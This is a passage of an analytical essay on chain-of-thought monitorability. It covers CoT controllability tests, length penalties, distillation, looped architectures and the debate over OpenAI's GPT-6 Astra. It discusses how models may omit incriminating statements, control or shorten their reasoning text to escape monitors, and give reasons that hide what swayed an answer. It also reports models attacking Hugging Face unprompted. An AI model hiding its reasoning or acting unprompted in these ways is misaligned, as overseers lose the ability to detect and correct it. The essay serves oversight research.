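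Buck Shlegeris, who reviewed an early draft for Redwood, mostly agreed and so considered about 80% of his concern answered. His remaining concern is about rare but important statements. In his example, GPT-5.4 Thinking writes that it wants power, but only in 0.1% of the trajectories that the faulty grader saw, and the grader penalizes only those trajectories. The model learns to leave such statements out while the rest of its reasoning stays the same, so its monitorability score doesn't change.

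The faulty grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, so Shlegeris's example involves 0.1% of 1.5%, or 1.5 trajectories in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too many.) If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which Redwood Research offers as a possibility, the penalized trajectories would still contain about 150 million. The run's actual size is a commercial secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the pressure was too weak to matter.

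OpenAI's comparison of graders can't settle this either. Two graders that both ignore the chain of thought may disagree about 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so the comparison wouldn't detect a grader whose verdict changed in 1% of cases because of the chain of thought. OpenAI also deliberately graded chains of thought in experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties it examined did not change substantially. But those properties included things like how confident the text sounded, and a model might learn to omit rare confessions faster or more slowly than it changes such properties.

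Shlegeris thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed signs of misaligned goals or similar evidence. Even if it did, he expects a monitor reading the text would notice most attempts at damaging actions. The greater loss would be that researchers missed a warning about the model's goals, and that later models learned from its outputs to omit the same signs. He also thinks indirect pressure and training on earlier models' text may well matter more than the accidental grading did, so chains of thought might not stay monitorable even if a company stopped grading them.

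His judgement depends partly on trusting OpenAI. The company added important details to its report after he asked for them, but he writes that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected what to publish.

### Following instructions about the text

Training pressure can change what a model writes even if the model has no general ability to control its text. Researchers call that ability CoT controllability and measure it by how often a model changes the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. A monitor can trust the text more if the model is bad at controlling it.

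In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test developed by researchers at the company and several universities. It contains over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge or programming with one instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding a certain word, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

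The researchers tested 13 reasoning models. The lowest score was 0.1%, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because OpenAI's figure leaves out that model, which was a year old by then.

The models understood the instructions. They obeyed similar instructions about their final answers in 38% to 69% of cases, according to The Decoder. Many also noticed that they were breaking a rule but kept breaking it. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 not to use "XOR" in its reasoning, it used the term, remarked on the mistake, and used it four more times.

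Larger open models did somewhat better than smaller ones. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores by at most four percentage points. Prompts found by an automated search also raised the scores, but most of the improvement disappeared on new kinds of instructions.

Longer reasoning lowered the scores, as one would expect. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each sentence, it will get through ten sentences without a mistake 90% of the time, but through 100 sentences only 37% of the time.

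Training that rewards correct answers also seemed to help. In one version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This makes sense because such training rewards a model for reasoning in whatever way works best, not for obeying instructions about its reasoning. Reinforcement learning also tends to make chains of thought longer, which may account for part of the fall.

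In March, a developer could reasonably hope that more reasoning RL would make the text harder for models to manipulate. The evidence was thin because the tenfold fall in controllability came from one small model whose RL covered only mathematics. OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. It began publishing scores for its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long.

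### The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra

Six months later, OpenAI reported much higher scores. Because length affects controllability so strongly, it compared chains of similar length. Among those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, the share that obeyed the instruction was:

| Model | Chains that obeyed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures cover only three question-answering benchmarks from the test, though OpenAI found that results on them correlate closely with results on the full test. Astra's lead held on all three benchmarks and for all eight types of instruction. Matching by length is an imperfect control because Astra usually writes less than Sol. A 1,000-token chain from Astra was probably written for a harder problem than a Sol chain of the same length, which would make Astra's lead more impressive.

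AISI also found a large increase in its own test, where Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. The higher figures for both models suggest that AISI's test was easier or involved shorter chains.

In one example OpenAI published, a physics problem came with an instruction to alternate between uppercase and lowercase letters throughout the reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its text discussing whether and how to follow the instruction, but didn't follow it. Sol switched to mostly mathematical symbols, which didn't satisfy the instruction either. Astra worked through the problem in alternating case from the start. In another, the instruction was to think about anything except the question, which was about a government official's nickname. Astra described a quiet room with a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

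These two examples may illustrate different abilities. In the physics example, Astra did the calculation in its text while controlling the text's form. In the other, it probably recalled the name without needing to reason, so the text could be about anything. A model that can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning will do better on instructions of the second kind, even if it is no better at controlling the reasoning it does need to write out.

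### Why controllability rose

The score rose markedly during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra. It was quite confident that changes to the architecture did not explain the increase, and fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought did not either. OpenAI had missed such grading in several earlier models, but by September it had a system for detecting it.

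OpenAI found that the increase in controllability was correlated with the rise in Astra's no-CoT ability. The example of the quiet room shows how no-CoT ability could raise controllability, but a more capable model might also improve at both. Astra's repeated layers make it less likely that no-CoT ability is the whole explanation. If those layers helped Astra think without text, and that ability then raised controllability, the architecture would be partly responsible, contrary to OpenAI's assessment.

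Researchers could separate the explanations by testing only problems that Astra nearly always gets wrong when it must answer immediately. If its controllability fell to Sol's level on these problems, greater no-CoT ability would explain most of the difference. If it stayed high, Astra would have become better at controlling text while using it to think. OpenAI reports that Astra can write very long chains that satisfy complicated constraints, which favours the second possibility. However, AISI found that Astra's control still falls considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

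OpenAI's November lifecycle study linked higher controllability to reinforcement learning and to training on text from other models. Training on other models' text can pass on unwanted habits, as Redwood warned. It might also help explain why Sol scored almost ten times as high as GPT-5.5, since controllability apparently did not rise this way during the reinforcement learning of models before Astra.

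Reinforcement learning lowers controllability in OLMo 3 but raises it in Astra, and the two models probably had very different training. The OLMo run rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. A commercial model is also trained to follow detailed instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. If training rewards a model for obeying instructions in its answers, the model may also become somewhat more likely to obey them in its reasoning. This indirect pressure would raise controllability without any grader reading the chain of thought. This is a guess, but it would explain both results. If it is right, the effect depends on what developers reward, and results from one kind of training are weak evidence about another.

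### What a controllability score leaves open

CoT-Control measures whether a model changes its reasoning when a user openly asks it to. Ideally, researchers would test whether a model with harmful goals of its own can shape its reasoning text to hide them from a monitor. OpenAI uses obedience as a stand-in because that situation is hard to create realistically, and it warns that results from its small set of instructions may overstate or understate this ability.

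The physics example shows how the score could overstate a model's ability to conceal its reasoning. Astra obeyed the instruction perfectly, but readers can still follow the calculation despite the odd capitals. A low score can also mislead, because a model might be able to obey but choose not to. GPT-5.5's discussion of whether it should comply suggests that its 1.7% score partly reflects reluctance.

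Models' control over their text may be an imperfect proxy for their ability to avoid detection. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at avoiding detection in some of the lifecycle study's tests. The researchers also stress that being able to change a chain of thought is not evidence that a model intends to deceive.

A low score on CoT-Control also doesn't rule out the effect that Baker and his colleagues found. If training has taught a model never to mention cheating, the model leaves it out by default and doesn't need to control its text. It could fail every CoT-Control task and still write reasoning in which a monitor finds no sign of cheating.

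High controllability weakens one argument for trusting the text. Until 2026, optimists could point out that models were poor at keeping things out of their reasoning even when told to. This is no longer true of Astra when its chains are short. It may still be true of long chains, because the model has many more chances to include something it was told to leave out and, on a hard enough problem, also needs to write out its reasoning to solve it.

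## Shorter reasoning, distillation and the cost of text

Writing is the slow part of running a reasoning model, because the model has to generate tokens one at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 100 seconds, and adding machines does little to shorten the wait. Reading is much faster, because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once.

Long chains also take up memory. The hardware stores vectors for every earlier token, and the model compares each new token against them, so a chain ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Memory that holds one customer's long chain can't serve other customers. Reasoning RL multiplies the memory use and computation because the model makes many attempts at each problem.

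Developers therefore have reason to make models write less, whatever they think of monitoring. How much useful information a monitor loses depends on which text the models stop writing first.

### Making models write less

The most direct method is to charge the model for each token during reinforcement learning. For a chain c of |c| tokens, the reward becomes

R(q, a) − λ|c|,

where λ is now the price of one token. Suppose λ is 0.00001, so that a passage of 200 tokens costs 0.002 points. If the passage is a second check that raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 90.1%, it earns only 0.001, and training will tend to remove it. If it works out a result without which the chance would fall to 50%, it earns 0.4 and stays.

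In principle, then, training for shorter reasoning removes redundant words first and needed steps last. But a passage counts as redundant here if the final answer doesn't need it. Once a model is going to return the value that a badly written test expects, a sentence admitting this doesn't make it more likely to pass. That sentence is penalized as much as any other of the same length, yet it is exactly the kind of sentence a monitor is meant to detect.

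A length penalty on every attempt also rewards the model for failing quickly on problems it can't solve. Developers have several ways to avoid this. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties that are more lenient on long responses, so that the model can still reason at length about difficult questions. Another method rewards brevity on a problem only when all the model's attempts at it are correct.

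Developers can also set a token budget. In a method the survey describes, Aggarwal and Welleck specify a token count in the prompt and reward the model partly for meeting it. A hard cut-off is cruder because it removes the end of the chain regardless of what it contains. On an easy problem, the removed text is probably a last round of checking, but on a hard one it may be the step that leads to the answer.

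An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, lets the customer choose how much the model writes. At low effort, the model may leave out checks, do some steps internally without writing them down, or give up on an approach sooner.

Finally, developers can train a model on compressed traces. They might collect many correct solutions and keep the shortest, or have another model cut the steps it classifies as unnecessary for a reader. If that model shortens "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" to "340 + 68 = 408", a model trained on the short version has to learn to work out both products without writing them.

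### What a shorter chain loses

Much of what models write seems dispensable. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each written step, they used the model's internal vectors to estimate whether it had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The internal estimate and the text agreed at only 61.9% of the steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they classified, the internal estimate had stopped changing while the text continued as if the model were still deliberating.

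They also report that the model's internal answer never changed during these idle steps, but that is nearly true by definition, because they had picked out steps where the estimate barely moved. In a more informative test, they replaced such steps with other text, and accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. The amount of idle text varied a lot between tasks, though, and the mismatches were most common where writing out a chain of thought improved accuracy most, so a chain can evidently contain many idle steps and still be necessary as a whole.

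In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty that took account of whether the answer was correct, to measure what the penalty removes. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model's average chain of thought shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. Another model gave each chain a grade from 0 to 4 for coverage and another for legibility, the two qualities that Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had scored. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two grades.

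| Benchmark | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

If legibility had stayed perfect, the fall on GPQA-Diamond would mean that coverage dropped from about 3.6 to 3.0, a modest loss for removing two thirds of the text. The loss may be largest on GPQA-Diamond because the model's length training used questions from the same source. Later training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings, so shorter text alone can't explain the whole loss.

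Another of their measurements is less reassuring. They had the model continue from successive points in its chains to find passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than ten percentage points. If the penalty had removed only idle text, these influential passages should have made up a much larger share of the short chains. Their share was 29.0% before the penalty and 26.4% after it, with overlapping margins of error. The penalty seems to have cut influential and idle passages at roughly the same rate. The measure misses some needed steps, because writing a step that the model would always write anyway doesn't change the probability of the answer.

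### What it costs to keep more text

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the monitorability tax in their December 2025 paper. They pretrained a family of models with computing budgets that spanned a factor of 100, making the larger models deeper and wider, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. They then ran each model at many effort settings and compared the monitorability of different models at settings where they were equally capable.

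A smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. This may be because a larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more thinking without writing it down.

OpenAI gives no prices, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose both models solve 70% of a set of tasks. A network does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, not counting the extra work of looking back over a long text.

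| | Large model, low effort | Small model, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens written per task | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Operations per task | 0.8 quadrillion | 1.6 quadrillion |
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $2 |
| Cost of writing | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| Speed (tokens per second) | 50 | 200 |
| Waiting time | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |

The monitor also has to read the text. At 50 cents per million tokens, reading the large model's text costs 0.05 cents and reading the small model's costs 1 cent, which brings the totals to 2.05 and 5 cents. The tax is 2.95 cents per task, or about $10.8 million a year for a company that handles a million tasks a day. Customers would also wait five times as long, a delay that OpenAI left out of its comparison.

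The company could instead spend the 4 cents on the large model and let it write 2,000 tokens. If that raised the large model's success rate to 73%, choosing the small model would also mean accepting a success rate three percentage points lower. OpenAI found that the loss of capability in this second comparison was small.

The result has some weak points. OpenAI trained each model only once, measured capability on the kinds of task the models had trained on, and found that its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The trade also works by replacing a large model at *low* effort with a smaller one. If the largest model can solve a problem only at its highest effort setting, there may be no smaller model that can solve it, however much it reasons.

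A company can avoid generating long chains of thought on every task by asking the model for more text afterwards. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after a model had answered, with the original reasoning still in its context. This generally improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up and not the new chain of thought behind it. OpenAI considers the results preliminary.

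### Distillation with and without the steps

Length penalties and effort settings change how much a model writes while reasoning. Distillation can give another model what the first worked out in text, with or without the text itself.

It starts with a teacher model that works through many questions and writes a chain of thought c and an answer a for each question q. The developer usually discards the wrong answers. If the student then trains on the full traces, training minimises

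−ln π(c, a | q) = −Σ ln π(cₜ | q, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁) − ln π(a | q, c),

where π is the student's probability for the text. For 17 × 24, the student learns to write 340, then 68, then 408, and each number is easy to predict from the ones before it. It learns to solve the problem the way the teacher did, by writing out the steps.

If the developer deletes the chains, training minimises only

−ln π(a | q).

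Now the student has to predict 408 directly after the question. Training adjusts its layers to do this. If this succeeds, the student computes in a single pass what the teacher worked out over several readable lines, and its output contains none of those steps.

Students trained on full traces still write out their reasoning, but the text doesn't always match their thinking. DeepSeek made such students by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, and Li, Yang and colleagues compared them with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Internal and written answers agreed about 72% of the time for both models at 7 billion parameters. Agreement was higher in the student at 14 billion (56% against 50%) and lower at 32 billion (56% against 66%). Xin tested Alibaba's distilled Qwen3 models on the letter puzzle and found that they gained only a little ability to solve it without text.

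Training on answers alone often fails when a problem takes many steps, as it did with the shuffled cups. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber described a more gradual method. They first trained a model to write all the steps, then removed the steps little by little from the beginning of the chain, training the model further after each cut, until only the answer was left. At each stage, the model had to learn to do only a small additional part of the work without writing it out.

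With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. Ordinary training on answers failed beyond four digits. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved more than half of the GSM8K word problems without written steps.

Both tasks suit the method. To multiply two nine-digit numbers, a network can compute all 81 single-digit products at once and then add them in a few rounds, and school word problems rarely take more than a handful of steps. A plan with hundreds of steps that depend on earlier ones would be a much harder test.

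Evidence on harder tasks is mostly indirect. Estimates of the no-CoT time horizon for leading models are still in minutes, so distillation can have moved only a limited amount of work into single passes so far. OpenAI's lifecycle study didn't list training on model-generated text among the factors it linked to no-CoT ability, which is some evidence against distillation being the main cause of the recent gains.

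However, the line between distillation and pretraining is blurred. Reasoning models now write a great deal of code and prose that people publish without the chains of thought behind it. A new base model that learns from this material is in effect training on answers alone, even if nobody planned it, and this may partly explain why better pretraining improves no-CoT ability. Writing a long program also gives the new model many forward passes, so it can work out the later parts as it goes, but a monitor reading the program wouldn't find the reasons for it.

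### How little Astra writes

GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are often very short. In its ordinary monitorability tests, OpenAI found that Astra wrote less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left its chain empty or nearly empty. The difference was substantial when both models ran at medium effort, which made Astra look especially hard to monitor in that comparison. OpenAI attributes most of the overall fall in monitorability to short chains that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that Astra resolves elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. On OpenAI's launch page, the chief executive of Higgsfield AI, a customer, says Astra used up to 20% fewer tokens than other models the company had tested, though a testimonial in an announcement is weak evidence.

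OpenAI's system card says that Astra seems to have "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". If mainly the propensity fell, a higher effort setting or different training might bring the text back. But if Astra now needs the text less, it could do without any text that came back.

The test results suggest that chain length explains only part of Astra's disadvantage against Sol. When Astra wrote longer chains, most of the disadvantage disappeared in three of the test environments, including one with programming tasks that can't be solved honestly. But two others still showed a gap at the same length. In one of them, a health question included the patient's own opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, while even its longer chains gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did,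 so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra.

The length of a chain doesn't show why a model wrote so little, because a length penalty in training and a greater ability to reason without text can both shorten it. An empty chain followed by a correct answer is more informative, because it shows that the model didn't need a written chain on that attempt, unless it did its working in the answer itself.

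### How low the floor is

If some problems require written steps, shortening has to stop somewhere. Suppose a task has D dependent steps and a model can do d of them in one pass. The model then has to write at least

⌈D/d⌉ − 1

tokens before the pass that produces its answer. For a task with 60 steps and a model that can do three per pass, that makes 19 tokens. A successor that can do six per pass needs only 9, and one that can do all 60 needs none. Real chains will be much longer than this minimum, because an intermediate result often takes several tokens and models don't divide the work so neatly.

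As a model gets better at solving tasks without a chain of thought, d rises. The minimum amount of text therefore falls for every task that still needs some, and reaches zero for each task the model can now finish in one pass.

With a length penalty, the written reasoning tends to shrink as the model needs less of it. Take the 200-token passage that incurred a penalty of 0.002 points, and suppose the model has a 90% chance of success if it writes the passage and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Training will keep the passage. If better pretraining raises the chance of success without the passage to 89.9%, writing it adds only 0.001 points, which is less than the penalty, so it will tend to disappear even though the penalty hasn't changed. Without any penalty, the model might have kept writing the passage even though it barely helped.

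Anwar and colleagues' experiment doesn't show where the floor lies. On GPQA-Diamond, the monitorability score fell by 0.18 in the first hundred steps of length training and by 0.14 in the second hundred, so it was still falling when the training ended. The 24 sentences that remained may be far more than the model needed. Because length pressure also favours shorthand, people could become unable to follow the reasoning before a model reaches the floor.

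The pressure to shorten reasoning should be weakest on the hardest problems. If 100,000 extra tokens at $10 per million solve a problem worth $500, they cost $1, and a developer would have little reason to train the model to save them. For routine requests that each bring in a fraction of a cent, even a few hundred tokens matter. Cutting costs would therefore leave long chains of reasoning for work that takes a skilled person many hours, and little or no text for anything the model can already do without written steps.

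## Looped and latent architectures, and GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also reduce a model's need for text by changing the network itself. Researchers have tried two main designs. In latent chain of thought, the network feeds one of its own vectors back to the first layer in place of a written token. In recurrent depth, the network still writes its tokens but runs some of its layers several times before each one, which lets it do more computation between them.

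### Replacing words with vectors

The best-known latent design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The model reads the question as usual, then a marker switches it to latent mode. In this mode, it uses the final layer's output vector as the next input instead of picking a token after each pass. After a set number of passes, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer.

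Hao and colleagues first trained the model to write out every step. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors and trained the model to produce the remaining text. Next they replaced the second step, and so on. The vectors had no target values. The error signal from the later text passed back through the vectors and adjusted the weights that produced them.

They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using the GSM8K word problems and a set of logic puzzles called ProsQA. They compared it with the method of Deng, Choi and Shieber, which also deletes written steps gradually but puts nothing in their place.

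| How GPT-2 learned to answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| After written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| After Coconut's vectors | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Immediately, after gradual deletion of the steps | 30.0% | 98.2% |

On the word problems, using vectors gave about two thirds of the accuracy gain from written steps, with about a third as many passes. On the puzzles, the model did far better with vectors than with written steps. A ProsQA puzzle lists links between categories, such as "every A is a B" and "every A is a C", and asks which of two categories an item belongs to. A written step commits the model to one link, which may lead to a dead end. Hao and colleagues found signs that a vector can represent several possible links at once.

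But gradual deletion did just as well on the puzzles without any vectors, so the model didn't need them there. When Hao and colleagues dropped the gradual schedule, Coconut's score on GSM8K fell to 14.4%, slightly below the score for answering immediately. The training schedule seems to have mattered at least as much as the vectors. The model was also tiny, and written steps still scored higher on mathematics.

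A monitor with access to a network's internals may still work when the model doesn't reason in words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, and tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. For latent reasoning, a monitor can examine the activations or translate the vectors back into text. How well the monitors did depended more on the task and on their access to the network's internals than on whether the model had reasoned in words.

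This is mildly encouraging, but reliance on a hint is one known property that researchers can plant and test for. Recognising an unfamiliar plan from a series of vectors would be much harder. The latent chains in this kind of work are also short, and outside auditors seldom have access to a commercial model's internals.

### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model with recurrent depth. It has only eight layers. Two process the input, four form a block that the network runs repeatedly, and two produce the next token. The block starts from a random vector. On each run, it combines its current vector with the output of the first two layers, so the input continues to affect the computation. With 32 runs, the data pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model produces a token.

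During training, the number of runs varied at random around an average of 32, which taught the model to work with different amounts of looping. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, the model was close to its best after eight runs. On GSM8K, where it still wrote out its steps, it solved almost no problems with one run but over a third with 32. An ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison solved about a fifth as many of these problems as the looped model at the same early stage of training.

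Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed to *AI 2027*, explains the depth of a looped network with a four-layer example. Without loops, the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the network runs layers 2 and 3 three times, the path becomes

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4,

which is eight layers of processing. In general, a network with L layers that runs m of them k times has a depth of

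L + (k − 1) × m,

or 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 in the example. For the purpose of monitoring, this network is about as deep as an ordinary one with eight separate layers.

The looped network isn't as capable as one with eight separate layers, because looping adds no parameters. A transformer layer has roughly 12 × width² parameters, or about 0.8 billion at a width of 8,192. Eight separate layers would therefore have 6.4 billion parameters, while the looped network's four layers have 3.2 billion.

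Suppose layers 2 and 3 have learned to look up one person's manager, and a prompt says that Anna reports to Ben, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Dev. One run through those layers gets from Anna to Ben, and three runs get to Dev, because looping lets the network repeat the lookup on its own result. More runs won't supply the name of Dev's manager if neither the prompt nor the parameters contain it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this distinction in 2025 with Ouro, a family of openly available looped models. Looping made a model better at combining facts but didn't increase how many it could store for its size. They reported that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, running their layers four times, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks.

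The saving there is mainly in memory, since running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 10.4 billion once. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Because looping itself doesn't reduce the arithmetic, those savings would have to come from something else, such as less training or shorter answers.

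### Why a company wouldn't loop a thousand times

Loops and written tokens draw on the same computing budget. Suppose a customer's request pays for one million layer runs, leaving aside the cost of looking back over earlier text. A network with 100 layers could spend them in several ways:

| Layer runs per token | Tokens | Sequential steps in total, at most | Sequential steps between tokens, at most |
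|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no looping) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Every row has the same total number of sequential steps. Looping increases the number of steps between one written token and the next. This lets the model keep a thought in its full vector for longer before reducing it to a token, but leaves it fewer tokens for recording exact intermediate results and gives a monitor less to read.

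A company that wants the most capable model at a given price would therefore choose some intermediate number of loops. Astral Codex Ten guesses that OpenAI found the best balance at two to four loops. It also reports an estimate from Fable, one of Anthropic's models, that doubling the layers by looping gains 0.03 of a model generation, while doubling the number of real layers gains about 0.25. A language model's guess is very weak evidence for these numbers, though the ranking agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results.

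Further runs also stop helping at some point. Geiping and colleagues found that, for many tokens, the looped vector settles and then another run barely changes it. So the compute required limits looping, at least for now. But the best balance depends on how well a network uses its loops, and better training methods could shift that balance towards more loops.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra was released, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. According to the report, the technique improved performance and made models reveal less of their thinking. *The Information* added that this reduced visibility wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and that the worry was about companies taking the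 technique much further.

Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that the decision was "potentially reckless".

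Wildeford was thinking of an incident in July, when several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

Pachocki replied in a post on Wednesday, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). He feared that confused reporting would set off "a race into unmonitorability". By his account, the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He conceded that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes to the architecture. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the post.

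The reply answers the worst reading of the report. A looped reasoning model still writes a chain of thought, and each new token still starts from the last one, although the runs inside one token are unreadable. Kahn's article, for instance, describes the final answer as the only text that a looped model produces, which isn't true of a looped reasoning model.

Some critics became less worried about Astra but remained worried about further steps in the same direction. Thomas Larsen, of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, had at first expected researchers to lose most of the evidence that chains of thought provide. After Pachocki's post, he called the news great because the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor. He still urged companies to go no further until they have much better ways to inspect and align models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice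 GPT-4's effective layers, but thought the risk of sliding towards many loops was very bad. Greenblatt had already assumed in his first post that the recurrence was limited. His biggest concern was that companies would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, then pointed out that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He asked Pachocki to help create an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Several experts similarly told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI making the technique respectable.

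The best argument on OpenAI's side is that nobody complained when companies added more layers to their models. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the argument with invented figures, in which GPT-4 has 120 layers and Astra reaches 180 by looping. A rival could have built a model with 180 separate layers without anyone noticing, and that model would be no easier to monitor.

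I think the argument succeeds for Astra and fails as a general defence.

Adding layers to a network is expensive because each one adds parameters to train and store, and this expense has kept networks shallow. Looping through the existing layers more times adds no parameters, so a company can deepen its next model much more cheaply.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability mainly to greater intelligence. Korbak, who still worked there in September, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the fall came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes to the architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. But he said that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that it had not come. According to Understanding AI, he and the two colleagues dismissed with him had warned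 that OpenAI's models might be gaining a new way to hide their thinking.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that intelligence explains much of the fall but argues that it can't explain all of it. Astra lies well off the earlier trend, and as far as he knows nobody predicted a drop of this size. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter" and lists several possible causes. Recurrent depth must contribute something, even if OpenAI is right that the effect is small. Training may have put accidental or indirect pressure on the text. Astra's pretraining data may have contained many discussions of companies reading chains of thought, from which a model could learn that someone is watching.

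Mowshowitz also points out that the fall was concentrated in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model's reasoning could count against it. If extra depth were the only cause, written reasoning should shrink on any task that is easy enough, whether or not it could count against the model. So this pattern favours some form of pressure on the text. The pattern isn't decisive, because those tests may also need less written reasoning than the others, and Mowshowitz notes that monitorability held up better where the task required a chain of thought.

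Extending Greenblatt's trend gave a no-CoT time horizon of about 7 minutes for Astra, while the UK AI Security Institute's provisional estimate was about 30. If the horizon grew in proportion to depth, which is a generous assumption, doubling the depth would raise the horizon from 7 minutes to 14, and tripling it would raise the horizon to 21. The loops would then explain a substantial part of the difference, and better pretraining, contaminated test problems or something else would explain the rest. Nobody has published the real relationship between depth and horizon for a model of this size.

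OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, which makes it harder to dismiss architecture as a factor. Inc. Russia says the study links the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and cost-cutting, as well as to rising capability. This doesn't contradict Pachocki outright, because architectural changes can improve no-CoT reasoning in general even if Astra's few loops contributed little.

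Looping may also make a base model better at predicting text, and then part of its effect will show up as intelligence. A fair test would compare a looped model with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well. If the looped model could do more without written steps, the loops would have an effect beyond better text prediction.

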